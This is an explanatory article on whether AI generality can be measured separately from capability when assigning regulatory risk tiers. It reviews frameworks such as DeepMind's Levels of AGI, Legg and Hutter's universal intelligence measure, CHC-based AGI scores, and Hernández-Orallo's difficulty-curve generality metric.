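# Can generality be measured separately from capability for AI risk tiers?

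## Generality, capability and risk tiers

Generality is the range of tasks an AI system can handle, and capability is the level of difficulty up to which it succeeds. Several laws and policy proposals sort AI systems into risk tiers, each with its own safety or legal requirements. Some sort partly by generality. The EU AI Act, for example, has a category for models that display "significant generality". There is no agreed measure of generality, and it is not settled whether a good measure would give regulators any information that a capability score does not.

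Two systems from 2020 illustrate the difference between generality and capability. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and does nothing else. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error in a blind competition on newly solved structures was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

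GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could respond to almost any written request, but it did most tasks badly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested it on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It averaged 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, 34.5% for non-specialists hired online, and an estimated 89.8% for experts. Its scores ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy, and it fell short of expert level in every subject. AlphaFold could not be given this test because it cannot read the questions.

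The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) compares AlphaFold and GPT-3 and puts both in the same tier. AlphaFold outperforms every human at an important task in biology. GPT-3 outperforms no expert at anything, but nobody could have listed in advance what people would use it for. Someone who thinks harm comes from exceptional skill will want to move AlphaFold to a tier with stricter rules, while someone who thinks it comes from unforeseen uses will want to move GPT-3 there instead.

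Peak capability is a system's level in the domain where it is strongest, or in the domain that matters most for a given harm. These two levels can be far apart. GPT-3 was strongest in foreign policy, but a regulator worried about chemical weapons would look at its chemistry score, which was near chance.

### From two columns to five grades

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) objected that people conflate generality, capability and control (roughly, how reliably and deliberately a system acts) when they talk about "intelligence", and proposed measuring each one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) published the version that caught on, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They wanted to give some structure to the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system at least as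 capable as a human at most tasks. Their grid has rows for levels of performance, their word for depth of capability, and two columns for generality.

| Performance level | Narrow: one task or a well-defined set | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: on a par with an unskilled person, or a little better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
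| Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults or higher | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| Expert: 90th percentile or higher | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| Exceptional: 99th percentile or higher | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A system earns a general rating by reaching the required level on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them Emerging overall. (The best language models have since moved well beyond that level.) The same language models therefore appear in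 both columns of the original grid, as competent narrow AI when the task is a short essay and as emerging general AI when all tasks are counted. The column depends on which tasks the assessor has in mind as well as on the system.

Other papers have adapted the layout. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general. *OS-MAP* (2025) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, with five levels of automation on one axis and three scopes of generalisation on the other.

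The weak point of the grid is its horizontal axis, generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. They acknowledge that this leaves open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They decline to name a figure such as 90% for the share. The result also depends on the target level. On a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 reaches expert level in none but scores above 25% in all of them, although a subject may have as few as 100 questions, and 26% on 100 questions is indistinguishable from luck. GPT-3 is therefore either completely general or not general at all on this test, depending on which target level is chosen.

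In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to a different feature, the lack of any grades between narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing the degree. They propose five grades above a null grade, G.0, which is for systems that can do nothing in any domain. A G.1 system masters a single task, such as one game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. A G.2 system handles a family of similar tasks. A G.3 system works across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. A G.4 system works across most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system works across all of them.

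Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-grade scale distinguishes between systems that Morris and colleagues would simply call narrow. AlphaGo, which plays Go, gets G.1, and a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because driving combines many related tasks. The scale is less helpful for language models. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude, which can also use tools such as a web browser, higher on each of the other three properties they grade (autonomy, power to affect its surroundings, and complexity of goals). If regulators most want to tell successive language models apart, five grades may be little more useful than two.

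The names of the grades use the word "mastery", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't define what level of performance counts as mastery. They grade ChatGPT-3.5 as G.3 because it can complete tasks like translation and advice, with no test of how well it does them. The grades are therefore informed judgements that still include an unstated performance threshold. Even specialists can confuse generality with performance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, accurately reports the objection to the narrow/general split, but the same passage introduces the five *performance* levels of Morris and colleagues as gradations of generality.

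DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), drops the two-axis picture. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues still want systems to be both highly capable and highly general, but they propose scoring each system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and showing where each score falls in the range of a human sample. A broad system is then one with no very low scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by contrast, describes breadth and depth as two parts of general intelligence but reports a single score from 0% to 100%. That score alone can't distinguish a system that is mediocre across many areas from one that is excellent in some and weak in others.

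### Three meanings of "measured separately"

The question of whether generality can be measured separately from capability combines at least three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

The weakest claim is that generality and capability are different *concepts*. How many kinds of task a system can do is a different question from how hard a task it can do, as AlphaFold and GPT-3 show. The performance bar complicates the definition, but once the bar is fixed, counting the tasks that clear it is still different from finding the hardest one. *OS-MAP* can safely call its two axes "orthogonal" in this sense. Only data can show whether real systems spread out over the resulting grid or line up along its diagonal.

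The next claim is that the *scores vary independently* across real systems. Whether this is true depends on which systems are compared. Across all of AI, including chess engines and protein predictors, a high level in one domain does not guarantee breadth. Among large language models, though, the scores could rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, and the three smaller ones scored at about chance. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised the average in all four subject groups: from 27.1% to 40.8% in the humanities, 25.6% to 50.4% in the social sciences, 24.3% to 36.7% in science and mathematics, and 26.5% to 48.8% in the remaining subjects. This is one family of models on one test, but the pattern counts against independence, and it resembles what psychologists call a general factor in human test scores. Burden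 and Hernández-Orallo point to an opposite effect, since the more a system specialises, the less computation it may have left for other kinds of task. They concluded that the properties are "clearly not orthogonal nor directly correlated", so the relationship has to be measured.

The most demanding claim, and the one that matters for policy, is that a generality score improves predictions of harm even when capability is already known. Psychometricians call this added predictive value "incremental validity". A research project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took up the underlying question of whether more generality brings higher risk. Its public description, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, treats generality as a complement to performance.

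A hypothetical example shows how the two concepts can differ even when both of the stronger claims fail. Suppose a laboratory tests four models on ten kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty. It measures capability as the highest level a model passes on any kind of task, and generality as the number of kinds of task the model passes at level 1. It then counts each model's serious incidents per million uses.

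| Model | Capability (level) | Generality (kinds of task) | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Generality and capability have clearly different definitions, but the generality score is exactly twice the capability score in every row, so the two do not vary independently. Incidents double with each level of capability. Because this rule already predicts incidents exactly, adding generality cannot improve the prediction.

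These four models don't show that breadth is harmless, because they can't be used to separate harm caused by breadth from harm caused by skill. That would take a model that breaks the pattern, such as a model E that reaches level 4 in only two kinds of task. If E also causes 8 incidents per million uses, generality still adds no information about risk beyond what capability provides. If E causes 3, generality does add information, and a tiering rule that ignores it will treat E too harshly.

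Real scores won't be this closely correlated. Even a correlation of 0.9 between generality and capability leaves 19% of the variation in one unexplained by the other (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). That remainder might be measurement noise, or it might be the part that matters for harm. A high correlation therefore makes added predictive value harder to detect, but doesn't by itself rule it out.

### What a tier is for

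In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define risk tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards apply. This is meant to make developers and governments decide what they will tolerate before they consider a particular product. In one illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

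Ideally, risk tiers would sort AI systems by expected harm. Nobody can estimate that well for most AI risks, so tiers rely on proxies, usually capability tests but also training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts and found wide agreement that training compute should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy. Generality would be another proxy and deserves the same suspicion.

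A poor proxy for risk can lead to two errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, writing about an agent's power to affect its surroundings, describe them as burdening low-impact systems and under-protecting against high-impact ones. Sorting by capability in the strongest domain leads to the first error. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human, so it would land in the top tier and its developers would have to write safety plans. Sorting by generality alone can lead to both errors. GPT-3 would face strict duties despite its chemistry score, while a hypothetical program that only designs pathogens would face none.

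Sorting by capability in the domain that matters for the harm handles all three of these cases correctly, so a rule based on generality would need to improve on it. But sorting by capability works only for harms somebody has thought to test. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests can miss risks in "jagged" profiles, where a system is strong in one area and weak in the next, and that a test result is only a lower bound on what a system can do. A model that attempts every kind of task has far more areas where an unexpected strength could go unnoticed than a chess program does.

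## Choosing the tasks

Every generality score depends on the tasks used to measure it. Nobody can test a system on everything, so whoever designs the score must decide where the tasks come from, what counts as one task, how to group tasks into domains, and how much weight each domain gets. Any of these decisions can change a system's rating from general to narrow, even if the system stays the same.

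### What counts as one task

Task diversity is the number of distinct kinds of task that a test or a system covers. Counting them requires a rule for when two tasks are of the same kind, and the obvious rules give odd results. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use case could be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text, the model's basic operation). The first label makes the model look very general, but by the same logic the encryption software that protects the messages is more general still. The last label makes the model look specialised. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise the problem because discussions of the EU AI Act often equate generality with the diversity of a system's use cases.

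They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, using the functions in its programming interface as a guide. They concede that this isn't fully rigorous, since some functions are broader than others. Chatbots are an extreme case. A single function that accepts and returns any text covers translation, legal advice and coding, but adds only one to the count.

A regulator could fix a level of detail for defining tasks in advance and apply it to every system, without settling what the correct size of a task is. This would at least stop developers from splitting or merging tasks to suit their own products, though a different level of detail could still produce a different ranking.

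### Ten tasks or two domains

Suppose a test consists of nine language tasks, such as summarising and translating, and one robotics task, picking up a cup. A language model passes all nine language tasks and fails the robotics task. A robot arm picks up the cup and can do nothing else.

| Way of counting | Language model | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, equal weight | 9/10 = 90% | 1/10 = 10% |
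| Two domains, equal weight | (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% | (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% |

If "general" means scoring above 60%, the language model is general when tasks are counted and narrow when domains are counted. Counting domains also gives it the same score as a machine that only picks up cups. Both calculations are correct, but counting tasks assumes that translating differs from summarising as much as it differs from grasping a cup, and counting domains assumes that all of language should count no more than one movement.

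Correlations between scores are of some help in grouping tasks into domains. If every pair of *n* tasks has a correlation of ρ, their average score carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent tasks. Nine language tasks with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to 9/8.2, or about 1.1, independent tasks. But the correlation depends on which systems the tester compares. It would be much lower across a collection of specialised translators and summarisers, and the same nine tasks would then look like several domains.

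A published formula has much the same structure as the cup example. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, gives half the weight to a system's average score in four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) and half to its score in a single sensorimotor domain. A system with perfect reasoning and no body scores 50%. It would score 80% if all five domains had equal weight, and 100% if the sensorimotor domain were left out. To justify the formula, the paper cites evidence that the body is central to human cognition. That is a reason to include movement, but it doesn't explain why movement should count for half.

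### Every computable environment

One way to avoid picking tasks by hand is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any process that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a coin-guessing game. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

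Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Some environments must count more than others, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the principle of Occam's razor, which also underlies ordinary intelligence tests. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

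A toy version with three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long, shows the effect of the weights. A specialist with full marks in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner with half marks in the other two scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. By similar reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that mostly repeats whichever action has earned the most reward so far. But an agent that masters only the 2-bit environment scores 0.25 and beats the learner, even though it is narrower. Υ increases with breadth, but also with skill and with success in simple environments, so it doesn't isolate generality. The weights don't track difficulty either, since an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

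Υ also can't be computed. Establishing K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program gives the same description, which means finding out what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones will (the halting problem). Someone who finds a 50-bit program knows that K is at most 50 but may never learn whether it is smaller.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no exploitable pattern, even though they can check for only some patterns. A practical intelligence test could likewise estimate Υ from a finite sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a computable version, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes games as a practical substitute.

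Sampling does not solve a second problem, the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language that determines how long each program is. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a shift of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, with a suitably chosen machine, any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on the original machine, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. The construction gives a very large weight to an environment where an agent that departs from one chosen behaviour gets no reward forever after.

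Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter see no accepted account of which machines are natural, so a defender of the measure who insists on a natural one has no agreed way to choose it. Hutter helped to write both the most systematic task list anyone has proposed and the proof that its weights are subjective.

### Human abilities

Psychology offers a shorter list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its tasks from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. Most major IQ tests now draw on this theory. The paper scores an AI on ten domains, each worth ten points.

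| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains break down into narrower abilities. Memory storage, for example, includes recalling what a user talked about yesterday, and neither model earned a point for it. Graders follow written descriptions of the tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they may use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game but also lets two graders reach different totals.

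These were still the newest official scores in August 2026, when the *A Definition of AGI* website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is not a guide to current models. In a note accompanying Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

A theory of human abilities constrains the choice of tasks but doesn't settle it. One standard version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. The LAPITHS framework also draws on CHC theory but gives half the weight to a sensorimotor domain.

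The same 16-ability version treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while *A Definition of AGI* treats them as two. Merging them into one domain and averaging their scores leaves nine domains and raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Choosing which domains to include changes the score far more. GPT-5 scores 97% (29 of 30 points) on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, and 40% (28 of 70) on the other seven domains.

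*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes what CHC theory fixes from what it leaves open. People proposing an AGI test cannot revise the theory's structure to suit a favoured model, but they still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to combine scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that the overall score depends heavily on how domain scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics offset a very low score in memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that are progressively harsher on low scores, and takes the mean across the family. GPT-5's domain scores average 58% (one point above the published total), but its score falls to 24% under this method, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%. The harsher averages don't work when a score is zero, so they require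 an arbitrary choice of number to replace it. Fourati substitutes one millionth for GPT-5's zero in memory storage, which gives a geometric mean, one member of the family, of 16%. Substituting 1% would have given about 39%.

*A Definition of AGI* itself concedes that equal weights are one option among many. Its example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would be badly impaired despite the high total, and it recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. That is good advice for readers, but a law with a threshold still needs a rule for turning ten numbers into a decision. (An EU study of which models count as general-purpose works with four domains of ability.)

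### Jobs

A list of jobs gives evaluators a basis for choosing tasks beyond their own judgment, because employers already divide work into occupations and pay for each. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, samples tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The occupations are mostly done at a computer, so a high score shows that a model can do a broad range of office work, but reveals little about its ability in nursing or plumbing.

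Wages are an imperfect guide to choosing tasks for risk tiers. Few lawful jobs consist of running scams or designing pathogens, so a sample of occupations can miss the uses a regulator worries about. It covers those uses only where they rely on the same skills as ordinary work.

Some users also doubt the scores. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* collects several reactions, including one from Adam Karvonen, who knew the manufacturing tasks. GDPval put Anthropic's Claude Opus near human parity on them, at 47%, but Karvonen had found it "completely awful" at them. This is one person's judgement of one field, but a claim of parity should hold up when someone who knows the work checks it.

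Occupational tests also go in and out of use quickly. The company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on it, level with Gemini 3 Pro, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. In early 2026 the company replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered with harder ones, including tasks based on GDPval. VentureBeat reported that the best model scored 11.5% on another of the additions, a set of physics research problems. GPT-5.2, run at a higher reasoning setting than before, led the new index with 51. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed nine tests in the index, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general, and the GDPval tasks were no longer among them.

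Newer models show just as wide a spread. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathered the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis classes as knowledge work. The percentages aren't on a common scale, and no accepted rule exists for combining them.

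### Benchmarks of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure general ability. They take their title from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything but whose rooms follow no system. They see the same haphazardness in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated both as milestones towards general vision or general language understanding, although the tasks were largely the ones that their creators could easily assemble. A larger collection would have the same problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users claim it does.

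Raji and colleagues write that a legitimate test of general abilities would choose its tasks systematically or on the basis of a theory of those abilities, so they don't reject benchmarks as such. The tasks in Legg and Hutter's sum are chosen systematically, and those in the CHC list are based on a theory, so the criticism that tasks are chosen haphazardly doesn't apply to either. The criticism that benchmarks claim too much still applies if anyone presents the result as generality without qualification. A tiering rule could use a more modest claim, such as "competent across most office work", which a tester can check by sampling office work.

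In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) try to avoid a fixed list of tasks by defining a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from a distribution Q. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single underlying athletic ability, but this can't reconcile the three sports' conflicting demands. The third optimises average performance over all three sports and succeeds. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators can pursue generality without assuming a permanent set of core tasks or a hidden trait called intelligence.

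This adds flexibility, since new tasks can enter Q as people find new uses for AI. But the successful engineer knew that Q contained exactly those three sports. Dhar and colleagues still require a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", and someone has to choose the population that the sample represents. In the cup example, the language model scores 90% if Q picks any of the ten tasks with equal probability, but 50% if Q first picks a domain and then a task within it. Q is a weighted task list, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other task list.

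### Signs of a biased list

The simplest check is to regroup the tasks, change the weights within reason and see whether the results change. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's own score is much less stable, as the range from 40% to 97% showed. A ranking can therefore be stable even when it is unclear whether a model passes a threshold of, say, 60%, which matters because risk tiers depend on thresholds.

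A second check is to see which domains the failures are in. If a system passes nearly everything and all its failures are in a domain with one or two tasks, as with the language model and the cup, the high score may reflect how many tasks of each kind the designer wrote. Domains with no tasks are harder to spot because they produce no failures. Comparing the task list with one from a different source can reveal them. For example, CHC theory includes movement, which a list of computer-based jobs would leave out.

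The most direct way to check a task list is to have someone other than its designer draw new tasks from the population it claims to represent and test the same systems again. A large drop in scores suggests that the original tasks were unusually easy, or that developers had trained on them. Karvonen's complaint about manufacturing is an informal version of this check. A regulator could run a formal one by asking independent experts in each domain to write tasks before they see any model's results.

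## Measuring generality in a single system

A regulator with a sound task list still has to turn one system's results into a generality score. Morris and colleagues' levels and *A Definition of AGI* both do this by comparing the system with people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score that doesn't depend on how others perform. Under this score, a system is fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

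*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) explains the idea with a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still consider it general for multiplication. They wouldn't consider a calculator general if it could only multiply even numbers, because its failures wouldn't depend on difficulty.

### Why low variance will not do

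Defining generality as low variance in a system's scores across tasks would be simpler but flawed, because scaling up all the scores also increases their variance. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) gives an example in which one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks, and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's scores are double the first's, but their variance is four times as high.

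Rescaling the scores fixes that example, but it doesn't help when each answer is either right or wrong. If a system gets a proportion *p* of its answers right, the variance of its scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on the average score. Every system that gets 70% right has a variance of 0.21, whether it misses the hardest 30% of the questions or all the questions on one subject.

Testers can avoid this by grouping the answers into tasks and comparing the task scores, but then the result depends on the grouping. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each get 15 of 24 questions right. When the questions are grouped into six tasks of four, the variance in task scores is 0.016 for one agent and 0.203 for the other. The low-variance agent looks more general, yet it fails every question in one of the four subject domains. The high-variance agent answers the easy questions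 consistently and does badly only on harder ones.

### From a difficulty curve to a score

A difficulty curve plots one system's success rate against task difficulty. Psychometricians have long drawn similar curves for test questions, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) discusses "agent response curves" for AI. To draw a difficulty curve, a tester assigns each task a difficulty h, preferably based on a property of the task itself, such as the number of items to remember. The tester then calculates the system's average success ψ(h) at each difficulty.

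Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define capability as the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A system that always succeeds on tasks up to difficulty 5 and never on harder ones has a capability of 5. Adding more of the harder tasks would lower its average score but not change its capability.

Two curves can have the same area even if the successes come at different difficulties. The first moment of the curve captures where they come:

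M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks at which the system succeeds. For a system that does everything up to a cut-off and nothing beyond it, this average is exactly half of Ψ. The quantity 2M/Ψ − Ψ is therefore zero for such a system and positive for any other. Multiplying it by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread, which has the same units as difficulty:

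S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. A perfect cut-off has zero spread and infinite generality.

When the curve starts at 100% and never rises, the system can be treated as having a difficulty ceiling that shifts a little from task to task, and as succeeding whenever the task is below the ceiling. Ψ is then the ceiling's average height, and the spread S is its standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for a normally distributed ceiling.

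The table compares four systems, each with a capability of 5, on difficulties from 0 to 10. The last column gives the normalised score, which runs from −1 to +1.

| System | M | S² | 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off: always succeeds up to 5, never after | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Tapering: always succeeds up to 3, then 40% of the time up to 8 | 15.5 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
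| Flat: succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 25 | 25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reversed: never succeeds up to 5, always after | 37.5 | 50 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the tapering system, Ψ is 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. M is 3²/2 + 0.4 × (8² − 3²)/2 = 4.5 + 11 = 15.5, so S² is 2 × 15.5 − 5² = 6.

A specialist system can have a flat curve of success against difficulty. Suppose a test covers ten domains, with equal numbers of tasks from each at every difficulty, and a system succeeds at everything in five domains and nothing in the other five. It succeeds on half the tasks at every difficulty, so its normalised generality is 0. The tester can detect the problem without sorting the tasks into domains, which avoids many of the arguments about how to group them. But a system that succeeds at random on half the tasks in every domain has the same curve, so a flat curve shows only that success doesn't depend on difficulty.

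High generality also makes a system predictable. If a fully general system solves a task, it solves every easier one. If two systems are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

### An error in the normalised formula

The plain score 1/S has no upper limit, and it depends on the units of difficulty. Doubling every difficulty value doubles S and halves the generality score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use a normalised score to compare results from different tests. On a test with difficulties from 0 to *q*, a system with capability Ψ can have an S² anywhere from 0 to 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ). A flat curve is exactly in the middle, at Ψ(*q* − Ψ). The paper defines normalised generality as

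γ = −√[(S² − S²_flat) / (S²_max − S²_flat)]

This formula can't be right. Any system that does better on easy tasks than on hard ones has a smaller S² than a flat curve, so the fraction is negative and has no real square root. Removing the root gives

γ = 1 − S² / [Ψ(*q* − Ψ)]

This version runs from −1 to +1, as the paper says γ should, and gives the tapering system 1 − 6/25 = 0.76. Another possible repair is to take the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restore the sign, which keeps the same endpoints but gives 0.87. Both versions rank the systems in a test in the same order, although averages and correlations would differ somewhat. Hernández-Orallo's public R code (2020) includes data for many of the studies, so anyone who needs the exact figures can check which version produced them.

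### Mazes, rats and chess programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. They wanted to know, among other things, whether generality and capability rise together.

| Test | Test takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Letter series | The same people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
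| Object recognition | Humans, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess, Reykjavik 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games, difficulty from a human reference | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
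| Atari games, difficulty from ranks | The same | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

(The paper also lists a 2015 chess championship in Leiden, but with the same two figures as the combined letter series. Elsewhere it describes average generality as higher in Leiden than in Reykjavik, so the figures are probably a copying error.)

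In the maze test, each participant looked for routes that collected as many dots as possible in 23 mazes. Difficulty depended on features such as maze size and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so how capable people were barely predicted how closely their successes followed difficulty. About 13% of participants had negative generality, meaning they did better on hard mazes than on easy ones. A factor analysis of the same data found no dominant general factor, yet some individuals had very high generality.

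With only 23 mazes per person, though, a few lucky or careless answers can change a generality score considerably, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. Testing the same people on a second set of mazes would show how much of the variation in scores is stable.

The letter series provide clearer evidence that capability and generality can differ. Test takers had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a gap. The difficulty measure was Levin's Kt, which is related to the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula but also counts computing time. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions performed very well, with capabilities between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but missed easy ones that followed a different pattern. Among the 48 people, more capable participants tended to be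 more general. The correlation was 0.36, but with so few people, that is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.6.

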